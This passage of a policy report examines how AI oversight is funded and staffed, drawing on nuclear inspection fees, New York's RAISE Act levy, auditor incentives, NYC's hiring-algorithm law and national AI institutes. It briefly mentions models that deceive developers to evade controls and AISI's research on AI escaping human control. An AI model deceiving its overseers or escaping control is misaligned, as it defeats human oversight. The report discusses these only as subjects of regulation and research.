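where N is the number of items, d is the number a thief would have to take, and β is the chance of missing the theft that inspectors are willing to accept. For a 50% chance of detection, 17 cans would be enough. If each can held 8 kg, a thief would need only one, and inspectors would have to check 180 of the 200 for a 90% chance. Inspectors also measure some items very precisely, in case someone has taken a little from each.

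This method put much of the effort into countries with large civil nuclear industries, such as Canada, Germany and Japan, whether or not anyone suspected them. It also covered only the material that countries declared, so a 90% chance of detecting a theft from a declared store gave no protection against a weapons programme that used undeclared material. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, largely outside the material and buildings they had been checking.

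The IAEA has since developed the "state-level approach". Analysts consider a country as a whole and list the routes by which it could get material for a bomb, such as diverting reactor fuel or building a hidden enrichment plant. They then plan how to cover those routes with visits, satellite images and other evidence. Where the agency has found no sign of undeclared activity, it can make fewer routine inspections. Russia and some other countries objected that judgements about individual states could become political, a risk that a fixed formula largely avoids.

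An AI regulator could start the same way, by deciding how serious a failure a test must be able to detect and with what probability, and then calculating how many staff that requires. This works only for models the regulator knows about, so the regulator could miss a developer's unreleased internal models, as nuclear inspectors missed Iraq's undeclared sites.

### Who pays for the inspections

The Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act of 2019 requires the NRC to recover approximately 100% of its budget from fees, apart from excluded activities. The share was previously about 90%. Taxpayers fund the excluded activities, which include writing rules for advanced reactors and some homeland-security work.

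The NRC charges by the hour for work on a particular plant or application, including inspections. It divides most of the remaining cost, such as research and general rule-making, among licence holders as annual fees. In fiscal 2025 the hourly rate was $318, and the annual fee for an operating reactor was around $5 million. Under the ADVANCE Act, applicants for advanced reactors paid a reduced rate of $148 an hour from October 2025, which covers reviewers' pay but not most overheads.

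Hourly billing gives the NRC little financial reason to inspect more, because annual fees cover the rest of its budget. A regulator with ten plants and a $100 million budget, for example, might collect $30 million in hourly charges and $7 million from each plant in annual fees. If it halved its inspections but kept the same budget, hourly charges would fall to $15 million and each annual fee would rise to $8.5 million. The plants would save money overall only if the budget fell too. In practice, the 2019 law limits how far a reactor's annual fee can rise.

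The 773 hours a year that King proposed cutting at each site cost about $246,000 at $318 an hour, or $13 million across all 54 sites. These figures leave out the time inspectors spend preparing and writing reports. The hours would be worth their cost, even without counting the risk of a meltdown, if they prevented one outage like the one at Davis-Besse every 45 years, but nobody knows whether they would.

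There is no direct evidence that fees decided which inspection procedures the NRC shortened, and the cuts came after orders from Congress and the president. Plants pay for inspections by the hour, so they have a reason to press for fewer hours. King lists lower costs for plants among the advantages of his plan, and in the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *Hearing to Examine NRC's Proposed FY 2027 Budget* (2026), a senator praised the new programme for saving staff and money. But plants were also paying by the hour when inspections rose to nearly 2,400 hours a site, so billing didn't prevent an increase when the NRC thought one necessary.

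Charging plants for extra inspections may improve safety. NRC officials told GAO that plants must pay for the additional inspections that follow a poor result, which could give them a financial reason to perform well. However, accurate bills depend on accurate timesheets, and the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (2026) found that staff did not always accurately report the time they spent on cybersecurity inspections. Such errors could also mislead managers who rank procedures by findings per hour.

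Fees may have a stronger effect on the balance between inspection and licensing. The presidential order sets deadlines for decisions on new reactors and enforces them by limiting the fees the NRC can recover (POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026)). The agency could therefore lose money if a licence is late, but it faces no such penalty for shortening an inspection. The commissioners have told staff to prepare regional inspectors for licensing work as the agency shifts its focus that way. Crowell warns that the NRC has made this mistake before. Investigators of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island concluded that it had been too preoccupied with licensing new plants to pay enough attention to those already running.

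## Charging AI developers for their oversight

New York has chosen a simpler way to pay for AI oversight than the NRC's mix of hourly bills and annual fees. From 1 January 2027, the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will require the largest frontier developers to register with a new office and share the cost of running it.

### New York's levy

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and its final, amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Act covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 calculations, but only large frontier developers pay for oversight. These are developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. This test replaced one based on computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's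 *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The final wording, in New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires the Department of Financial Services, which houses the new office, to charge large developers "pro rata shares" of the operating expenses. These include all direct and indirect costs of administering the Act, so developers will pay for rent and managers as well as for the people who read their filings.

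"Pro rata" means in proportion, but the Act doesn't specify in proportion to what. The department could divide the cost according to revenue or the number of models each firm runs, or split it equally among firms. The office has the power to make rules, and a rule on this point would determine who bears most of the cost.

A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share. If it fails to file, the office can fine it $1,000 a day after a hearing. A year of fines would total $365,000, which could be less than the share it would have paid. But the office can also demand an amount equal to the unpaid assessments, and the state's Attorney General can seek the larger penalties when a developer fails to submit a required document.

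The revenue threshold exempts some developers whose work will take up the office's time. A firm with $400 million in revenue that trains a frontier model must still report critical safety incidents, and its larger competitors must pay for the office to review those reports. A start-up might spend billions of dollars on training before it has much revenue. A bill in Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would instead define a large developer as one that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development and earned more than $50 million over three years. A levy that used this definition would cover a well-funded start-up with modest sales.

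### The new office and its work

Governor Hochul announced the first full-time hire for the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) on 21 September 2026. Marc Gilman, former head of compliance at an AI security company, becomes deputy director (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Department staff specialising in technology regulation, cybersecurity and AI were already preparing for the Act, and more full-time staff were due to join in the following weeks and months, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*.

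Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* reports that New York's state budget sets aside $10.4 million for computer systems and a team to implement the Act, and that the state had not settled the office's final size. If half of that money went to staff who each cost $200,000 a year (both assumptions are invented), it would pay for 26 people for a year.

The office must set up channels for reports, review every critical safety incident that a developer reports, protect confidential filings and publish a list of registered developers. From January 2028 it must also produce an annual report. It may read incident reports from the public, pass information to other agencies and write rules that require more disclosure. The Act doesn't require it to test models or inspect developers, so it will probably spend most of its time on documents.

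Much of this work will arrive at the same time. Large developers must send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, and National Law Review reports that these are due within 30 days of the end of each quarter. If eight developers file and a specialist needs half a month for each summary, each batch will take four staff-months to read. The office can agree to a different schedule with a developer that requests one, which would spread the work out.

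The office may receive few incident reports. Under the Act, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or a loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. Developers must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives them to get around their controls. The FRONTIER Act would drop the death-or-injury condition for theft and loss of control. A regulator using its definition would receive more reports of near misses, which the NRC uses to track safety without waiting for a meltdown, but it would need more staff to read them.

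The reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, and the office's annual report will contain only anonymised totals. This confidentiality may make developers more willing to report frankly, but it also makes it hard for the office to use publicity, which for OSHA was a far cheaper deterrent than more inspections.

DIGIT will have other responsibilities too. According to National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026), Hochul proposed it as a central body to coordinate policy on matters such as social media, pricing algorithms and chatbots. Developers pay only the cost of administering the RAISE Act, so if an employee divides their time between chatbots and developers' filings, the office will need accurate timesheets to know how much to charge. The NRC's inspectors have not always recorded their hours accurately.

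The Attorney General announced a separate unit to lead enforcement of the Act on 17 November 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). The clause on assessments doesn't mention her office, so taxpayers may have to pay for its lawyers.

New York is funding model testing separately. Hochul launched a centre at Binghamton University, part of the State University of New York (SUNY), when the state opened its registration portal. The Paypers reports that the centre will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review developers' safety frameworks. SUNY (2026) puts the centre's initial funding at $30 million from donors led by Tom Secunda, a Binghamton graduate, and $25 million from the state.

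Binghamton University describes the state's contribution as capital investment, which usually pays for buildings and equipment rather than salaries. At $200,000 a year per evaluator, the centre could employ 15 evaluators for ten years by spending the whole gift, or six indefinitely by investing the gift and spending 4% of it each year.

Developers will therefore pay for the state to read their documents, while donors and taxpayers fund its tests of their models. Developers won't pay the salaries of the centre's evaluators, but the evaluators may still depend on them for access, because the Act doesn't require developers to let the centre test anything.

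### Sharing a $20 million budget

Suppose an oversight office costs $20 million a year and eight firms have to pay for it. If they share the cost equally, each pays $2.5 million. That is 0.25% of revenue for a firm that earns $1 billion and less than 0.004% for one that earns $70 billion.

The table compares equal shares with two other methods, using invented revenues that add up to $140 billion.

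| Firm's yearly revenue | Equal shares | Shares by revenue | By revenue, with a $5 million cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $70 billion | $2.5 million | $10.0 million | $5.0 million |
| $50 billion | $2.5 million | $7.1 million | $5.0 million |
| $10 billion | $2.5 million | $1.4 million | $5.0 million |
| $5 billion | $2.5 million | $0.7 million | $2.5 million |
| $2 billion | $2.5 million | $0.3 million | $1.0 million |
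| $1 billion (three firms) | $2.5 million each | $0.14 million each | $0.5 million each |

Dividing the budget by revenue charges small firms less than equal shares would, but the two largest firms then pay 86% of it. If the largest firm stopped operating in the state, the second-largest would have to pay $14.3 million, twice its earlier share. With equal shares, each remaining firm's payment would rise only from $2.5 million to about $2.9 million.

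A firm can't stop paying a compulsory levy the way a donor can stop giving, but it can sue, lobby for a smaller office or threaten to leave. It has more reason to do so if it pays half the office's budget than if it pays an eighth.

A cap is one way to limit this dependence. The European Union caps its supervisory fee under the Digital Services Act, and the last column of the table shows how a cap might work for AI. With the cap, the two largest firms pay half the budget instead of 86%. But other firms pay the difference, and the firm with $10 billion in revenue pays as much as the one with $70 billion. If the cap were set as a share of profit, a developer that loses money would also pay nothing, however much oversight its models needed.

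The definition of revenue can matter more than the cap. The RAISE Act's test for whether a developer is large includes affiliates' revenue. Suppose the department used the same measure to divide the cost, and the firm with $10 billion in AI revenue belonged to an advertising group that earned $400 billion. That firm would pay about $15 million of the $20 million, while the firm with $70 billion in AI revenue would pay $2.6 million. Counting only AI revenue would avoid this, but the department would have to check how each group divided its income between AI and other business.

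### Charges that favour some tasks

A levy raises the same amount whichever tasks the staff do, so managers can choose tasks by how much harm they expect each to prevent. Under a levy, a careful developer also pays as much as a careless one of the same size.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which inspects workplaces, charges its Fee for Intervention only when it finds a breach, which gives firms that break the rules an extra reason to improve. But if an AI office depended on such a fee, it would earn most from tasks where it most often found breaches.

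Suppose the team of six with one free month works 900 hours in total, and the office charges developers $300 an hour only when it finds a fault. Document reviews find a fault 60% of the time, so they would bring in $162,000 on average. A weapons test finds one 1% of the time and would bring in $2,700 on average, even though it was worth over thirty times as much as the reviews in harm averted. The office's income would also fall if the charge led firms to break fewer rules.

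A government could remove this incentive by sending the money to the treasury and giving the office a fixed budget. Firms would still want to avoid the charge, but the office's managers would gain nothing by looking for minor faults. Some firms would probably dispute findings they would otherwise have accepted, and these disputes would take up staff time.

American drug companies pay user fees towards the review of new drugs, and the fees come with deadlines for completing those reviews. An AI regulator funded this way would have a strong reason to finish pre-release tests on time. That would help developers plan their launches, but evaluators might have to stop at the deadline with too little evidence.

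Paid reviews could also take staff away from other work. Suppose a regulator has ten evaluators and charges $500,000 for each pre-release review. Twelve reviews a year, at eight staff-months each, take up 96 of its 120 staff-months. If developers submit three more models, the extra reviews use the remaining 24, and nobody has time to investigate incidents or build better tests. The three reviews bring in $1.5 million, enough to pay seven more evaluators at $200,000 each, but the regulator would still be short of staff until it found them.

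A regulator could combine user fees for reviews with a levy for everything else. The NRC does something similar, and its experience suggests that managers also need to protect inspection time when licensing work has deadlines and inspection doesn't.

### When the developer hires the auditor

Illinois's law, SB 315, requires independent private auditors to check each year whether developers comply with safety rules. It takes effect at the same time as New York's.

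California passed two laws on auditors in 2026. One sets standards for "independent verification organizations", which would employ AI evaluators, and the other creates a registry of evaluators, as Jefferson Public Radio reports. Governor Gavin Newsom also asked a group of experts whether the state should set standards for an adequate audit. The federal FRONTIER Act would require each large developer to hire an outside auditor every year. The developer could pay the auditor, but neither could have a financial interest in the other.

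An auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to report fewer faults. Suppose a developer pays $400,000 a year for an audit, and the auditor hopes to keep the contract for another four years, which would bring in another $1.6 million. If reporting a serious fault makes the developer 40 percentage points more likely to hire someone else, the auditor loses an average of $640,000 in future fees by reporting one.

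Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, proposes that companies and governments pool money to pay evaluators. Anthropic, an AI developer, has endorsed the idea. Pooling would stop a developer from paying late or offering a bonus for a favourable report. But if developers could still choose their auditors, the honest auditor in the example would risk losing the contract.

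In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly assigned pollution auditors to plants, paid the auditors from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their work.

The invented audit contract shows why these measures might work better together. Suppose a regulator rechecks one audit in five, and a recheck exposes a false report 80% of the time. A dishonest auditor then has a 16% chance of losing the $1.6 million of future work, an expected loss of $256,000. Honesty would cost the auditor $640,000, so rechecks alone wouldn't be enough. If the regulator also assigns auditors at random, an auditor no longer loses work by reporting honestly, and the 16% risk gives it a good reason to do so.

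Illinois or California could adopt this design, but random assignment requires enough qualified auditors to choose from. If a state had only four, and two had recently worked for the developer, choosing randomly between the other two would achieve little. A new auditor would also have to arrange secure access and learn the developer's systems each year. The regulator could reduce this repeated work by giving each auditor a nonrenewable three-year assignment.

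Rechecking an AI system is harder than retesting a factory chimney, because the developer may have updated the model since the first test. The developer would need to keep the tested version and the software around it. Repeating one full audit in five would also use about 20% more staff time. To reduce this, a second auditor could examine the logs and repeat only a few important tests. Siegel-Singh suggests that evaluators share their results so that others can judge the quality of the work. This would take even less staff time, but sensitive findings would need a restricted readership.

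The FRONTIER Act would pressure auditors in another way, by threatening their licences. It would create licensed verification organisations to assess the largest developers. The Commerce Department would have to revoke an organisation's licence if models it had verified fell short on safety. The organisation could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to act.

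This gives an auditor a reason to put bad news in writing. The threat may be weak for rare dangers, since a hidden weapons capability might never be discovered. Cautious auditors might also list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves, and officials would have to work out which ones mattered.

### Work without a customer

Developers create much of the need for AI oversight and can afford to pay for it. Even if eight firms each earned only $500 million, the revenue at which New York's levy begins, the state's $10.4 million oversight budget would be 0.26% of their combined revenue. With a levy, an oversight office also doesn't have to compete with schools and hospitals for tax money. It could avoid a budget freeze like the one Britain's equality commission has had since 2012, provided politicians let the levy grow with the office's workload.

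A state levy lasts only as long as the law behind it. Spangler reports that President Trump's executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. If a court suspended the RAISE Act, developers could stop paying the levy while the office still had to pay salaries. Some experienced evaluators may be reluctant to join because of that risk, and a reserve covering a year's costs would make the jobs more secure.

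A levy can fund useless tests as well as useful ones, so legislators will ask what the money has bought. If the office answers with the number of reports it has read, it will be under pressure to read more. It could instead publish the chance that its tests would detect a particular danger, a measure the IAEA uses to plan its inspections.

Each developer would prefer its competitors to pay for building better tests, because most of the benefit comes when evaluators use the tests on later models, many of them from other companies. A levy solves this problem by charging every developer. However, the RAISE Act's levy covers only the cost of administering the Act's own obligations, and a developer could argue that this excludes research on tests. Legislators could add test-building to the costs the levy covers, or the Binghamton centre could do the work with donors' money.

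Oversight of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is harder to fund. Their developers may earn little from them, and other people can alter the models long after release. A levy based on revenue can still raise money from a large company with other income, but there may be nobody to charge if the developer is a small laboratory or has no business in the state. A fee at release would raise some money, but it might discourage small laboratories from publishing models that researchers find useful. Tax money seems a better source because the risks and benefits are spread so widely.

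A regulator that bills for some of its work can protect the rest by reserving staff time for it in advance. The regulator with ten evaluators could set aside 24 staff-months a year for incidents and test-building, however many reviews developers request. If developers submitted 15 models instead of 12, three models would have to wait. Their developers would complain, and the reserve would be useful only if managers kept to it anyway.

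More money also doesn't create more evaluators, at least at first, and private audits need the same few people. If Illinois's law led to eight audits a year, each needing six staff-months, the audits would occupy four people full time. The developers would pay, but those four might otherwise have been testing models for dangerous capabilities. The audits might not achieve much either, because organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment is meant to satisfy a legal requirement, according to O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues.

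A dependable levy could pay for training, which adds to the supply of evaluators. Suppose ten experienced evaluators spend a fifth of one year teaching five newcomers. The office loses 24 staff-months of their work that year, but the newcomers can then provide 60 staff-months a year. Even if two newcomers leave to work for developers, the other three will provide 36 staff-months a year, more than the training took.

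## New York City's checks on hiring algorithms

New York City has enforced an audit rule for hiring software since 2023, similar to the private AI audits that Illinois is only now starting to require. The city agency responsible checked 32 companies and found one problem. State reviewers looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. The agency therefore probably found so few because of how it checked, more than because the companies were complying.

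### What Local Law 144 requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software that uses machine learning or similar methods to score, classify or recommend people for jobs or promotions, if the software "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's regulations, software meets this test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

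An employer can't use such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor can't work for the employer or the tool's vendor, or have a financial interest in either. The auditor doesn't need the city's approval. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. If the tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the "impact ratio" for women is 45% divided by 50%, or 0.9.

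American enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a discriminatory effect, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though it might face a claim under other discrimination laws.

The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will use the tool and which qualifications the tool will assess. Applicants may ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one. Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

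The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. It asks people who complain for the tool's name and type, which rejected applicants will rarely know unless the employer has disclosed them.

### The state's review

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller concluded that enforcement was ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

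The agency had received no complaints by September 2024, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). A vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports two complaints over the two years. *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), from the law firm Nelson Mullins, reports very few complaints but gives no number.

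To find out whether complaints were getting through, the reviewers called the city's 311 hotline posing as members of the public. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the test calls never reached the agency. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. The vendor's post mentions only 12 test calls, so the percentage is rough. If the hotline also lost three-quarters of real complaints, the two received would imply that only about eight were made, so something else must explain most of the lack of complaints.

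The agency had also reviewed 32 companies that had published bias audits, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems, which concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting. The agency had a formal workbook for investigations and could ask the city's technology office for help, but it used neither when deciding whether companies had broken the law.

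In its response, the agency cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It had little basis for saying so, since it received few complaints and its own reviews had apparently missed most of the problems. Timko and Schmidt report that the agency agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better reviews of bias audits and more use of the technology office. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

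The agency has since become more active. Samuel Levine, a former federal consumer-protection official, took over as commissioner in January 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) reports plans to add 71 posts to a staff of 450, and a new research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists. In September 2026 the agency announced a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash over its treatment of workers.

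Hiring software doesn't seem to be the agency's main focus. The commissioner's early priorities, according to Mondaq's *New York City’s Department Of Consumer Worker Protection*, include renters, immigrants, hidden fees and ads for jobs that employers never intend to fill. On 1 October 2026, the agency and two others warned that companies can't escape responsibility by blaming an algorithm, according to Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026). WilmerHale cites Local Law 144 as an example of the rules the agency enforces but describes no case under it.

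### Why a missing audit proves nothing

Anyone can look for a company's bias audit online. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023 for bias audits and notices to applicants, as a job seeker might. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers confirmed audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted audits and 12 had posted notices.

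The other 95% didn't necessarily break the law. An employer with no visible audit might not use such a tool, might never have heard of the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have posted an audit that the students didn't find, or commissioned one and chosen not to publish the results.

Many employers could also decide that the law doesn't apply to them. If two companies use the same software but one gives its score slightly less weight than an interview, only the other needs an audit. Outsiders can't see how much weight the score gets, so they can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation. The researchers call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

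Published audits probably make hiring tools look fairer than they are. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the Cornell sample were below 0.8. But in interviews for a companion study, auditors said many hiring tools, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. Publishing a bad ratio could help someone sue the employer for discrimination. Fines for not publishing could in theory reach $547,500 a year, but a lawsuit might cost more, and the agency was unlikely to notice the missing audit.

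In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for longer and found 116 bias audits in 44 reports published by November 2024. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although according to an industry report, over 98% of them use software to manage applications. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so this gap doesn't measure violations either.

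Missing data can also hide bias in an audit that follows the rules. In the earlier example, suppose another 50 men and 50 women didn't state their sex, and the tool advanced 30 of these men but only 15 of the women. Counting everyone, the selection rates would be 80 out of 150 for men and 60 out of 150 for women, a ratio of 0.75 instead of the published 0.9. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often conceal a breach of the four-fifths rule in this way.

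The *Null Compliance* team spent hundreds of hours finding and processing the audits, partly because the city does not collect them centrally and some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. If employers had to file every audit with the agency in a standard format, its staff could spend their time checking the contents instead of finding and processing the files. *Null Compliance* also recommends basing the law's coverage on what a tool is for rather than on how much weight an employer claims to give it.

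Sources disagree about whether the agency can act without a complaint. *Null Compliance* states that the law gives it no power to investigate on its own initiative, while Timko and Schmidt report that the law allows proactive enforcement. The agency can read public websites, but if a company has posted no audit, the agency would need the company's records or cooperation to learn whether it uses a covered tool.

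### Checking the check before cutting it

The two reviews of the 32 companies would lead a manager to opposite decisions about staff. Suppose the agency took two working days to review each company, or 64 days in all. It found one fault, which therefore took 64 days of work to find. Had it found 17, each would have taken less than four days. If staff on another task find an equally serious fault every ten days, a manager using the first figure would move people out of the company reviews, while one using the second would move people into them.

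A hit rate of about 3% could mean that 3% of companies have faults and the reviewers find them all, or that 53% have faults and the reviewers find 6% of those. In the second case, the agency should improve the reviews before adding staff.

Before cutting the programme, a manager could test this with one staff-month of work. She could randomly pick five of the 31 companies that passed and have a more thorough reviewer spend four days on each, for a total of 20 working days. If 16 of the 31 had faults, and the new reviewer could recognise them, the chance of finding no faults in any of the five would be about 2%.

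Suppose that correcting a fault prevents $50,000 of harm and that a staff-month on other work prevents $60,000. Thorough reviews of all 32 companies would take 6.4 staff-months a year. If 17 companies had faults, the reviews would prevent $850,000 of harm, compared with $384,000 from the same time spent elsewhere. Cutting the reviews would then allow a net $466,000 more harm a year, while the recheck costs $60,000. The recheck is worth doing if the manager sees more than about a 13% chance that the first reviewers missed problems on this scale. If her decision would stand for three years, a chance of about 4% is enough.

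Five clean rechecks wouldn't prove that the original reviews were good. If only four of the 31 companies had faults that the first reviewers missed, five rechecks would miss all four companies 48% of the time, and ten would miss them 19% of the time. A small recheck can expose a very poor review process, but it may not detect one that misses only a few faults.

The Comptroller's staff found potential problems, not proven violations, and one company may have had several. If each affected company had two, only eight or nine of the 32 companies had any. Still, if just four companies had a real violation, that would be four times what the agency found.

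The 32 companies were not a random sample either. They came from lists of published audits compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, so companies that ignored the law completely were left out. The share of violators among all covered employers may be higher or lower than among these 32. Measuring that share would require a random sample, as in the tax agency's research audits, and a way to make employers disclose which tools they use.

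Whoever does the recheck should also record how serious each fault is. Posting an audit on the wrong page may harm nobody, but a company that hides an impact ratio of 0.5 may be turning away thousands of qualified people.

### When complaints are a good guide

Using complaints to decide where to send staff takes little effort and lets an agency respond quickly to someone who has been harmed. New York's agency needs a method of this kind because it licenses and regulates nearly 80,000 businesses in 55 industries, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report On The Department Of Consumer And Worker Protection’s Enforcement* (2019).

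The same agency enforces the city's sick-leave law, where complaints work much better. In the two years to June 2021, the agency received 469 sick-leave complaints, and 4,854 employees won a total of about $2.7 million, according to the New York City Comptroller. Workers know when an employer has refused them paid leave, and they may get money if they complain.

A rejected applicant usually knows only that they didn't get the job. If the employer gave no notice, the applicant may not suspect that software was involved, so an employer that breaks the notice rule also protects itself from complaints. An applicant who gets a notice still can't see how the tool treated everyone else. A fine under Local Law 144 wouldn't compensate the applicant.

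Complaints can send staff to the wrong places even when the problem is easy to see. New York City's Comptroller found that the Department of Buildings' overreliance on anonymous 311 complaints had contributed to high fines for homeowners in Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods, according to a press release reproduced by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), a local blog.

A law can also have an effect without drawing complaints. Columbia News Service reports that some employers avoided AI hiring tools because of Local Law 144, even without enforcement, and one employer in the Cornell survey had stopped using them for jobs in the city. Nobody knows whether avoiding the tools reduced discrimination, because the people who replaced the software may be biased too.

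The DoorDash settlement requires a system that lets delivery workers send details of their trips directly to the agency, whose analysts can then look for violations. A similar system for job applicants could make their complaints more useful, because analysts might see a pattern across thousands of reported applications and results that no single applicant could see. But the people who chose to report might not be typical, and the agency would still need the employer's records to show that a tool was responsible.

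In AI oversight generally, complaints are most useful for faults that users can recognise, such as a chatbot that gives customers false information about refunds. They can't guide tests for weapons capabilities, because the first visible sign might be an attack. Employees and private auditors often see problems that the public can't. In New York, for example, auditors knew which employers had paid for a bias audit but not posted it. If auditors had to send every report to the agency, it could identify those employers without searching for them, but it would still miss employers that had never hired an auditor.

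## Government AI institutes and their choice of tests

New York's consumer agency lacked the technical staff to judge a bias audit, but some national governments have set up institutes with that expertise. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart test frontier models, but neither can make a developer act on the results. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has had that power since August 2026.

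### Money and staff

The UK AI Security Institute reports annual funding of £66 million (about $88 million) and a technical staff of more than 100. The US institute began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

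CAISI's $10 million is about one-eighth of the British AISI's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also counts half of a two-year, $10 million loan, which brings the American total to $15 million. By that count, AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, so CAISI probably employs a few dozen people.

Pay accounts for only part of AISI's spending. The New York Times reports that staff below the senior leadership earn up to £145,000, and that many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. If 100 technical staff earned the maximum, their salaries would total £14.5 million, or 22% of the budget. The rest has to cover computing, research grants, other employees and overheads. With extra money, AISI may therefore be able to run larger experiments sooner than it can hire more evaluators.

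HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises AISI an additional £120 million but does not specify the period. Spread over three years, this would raise its yearly budget by about 60%. The same Budget gives £40 million to a separate National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). Because the unit has its own budget, AISI will not have to spend its testing money on investigating incidents, but the unit will probably compete with AISI for staff.

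A US House committee has approved a bill that would give CAISI $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI will eventually need about $100 million, and he proposed an amendment for that amount but withdrew it. At AISI's spending of roughly $880,000 per technical employee, $20 million would support 23 technical staff and $100 million 114. CAISI seems to spend about half as much per person, so it might support twice as many.

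The centre would still have to recruit people who can test models. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the House committee that such people would easily earn more in the private sector. He wants the centre to attract them for "tours of duty", limited periods of government service. Short tours make recruitment easier, but training takes up a larger share of each one. If an evaluator stays for two years and needs six months to learn the work, she spends a quarter of her tour becoming fully useful.

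### What AISI chose to test

AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, lists six areas of risk:

- hacking
- the misuse of advanced science, including chemistry and biology
- crime
- autonomous systems that escape human control
- the manipulation of people
- society-wide effects, such as overreliance on AI or unstable markets

Two other groups work on measurement. One checks the tests' statistics and methods, and the other tries to get the best possible performance out of each model, so that a poorly designed test doesn't lead to an underestimate of its abilities. Because these groups are separate, an approaching launch is less likely to delay their work. Other teams work on safeguards and on ways of controlling models that misbehave.

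AISI chooses subjects by considering whether the harm could be severe and widespread or threaten national security, whether the most advanced AI makes it much worse, and whether a government research body is best placed to reduce it. AISI adds little by doing a study that a university would do anyway, however serious the risk. The worked allocation had no equivalent of this last criterion, because in that example only one team could do each job.

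The government narrowed the institute's purpose in February 2025, when it changed "Safety" in the name to "Security" and put more emphasis on security risks (techUK, *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda*, 2025). The institute's director, Beaumont (2025), welcomed a "clearer, more focused remit" in *Our 2025 year in review*. The agenda's six areas do not include discrimination. But the institute also began work on society-wide effects that year.

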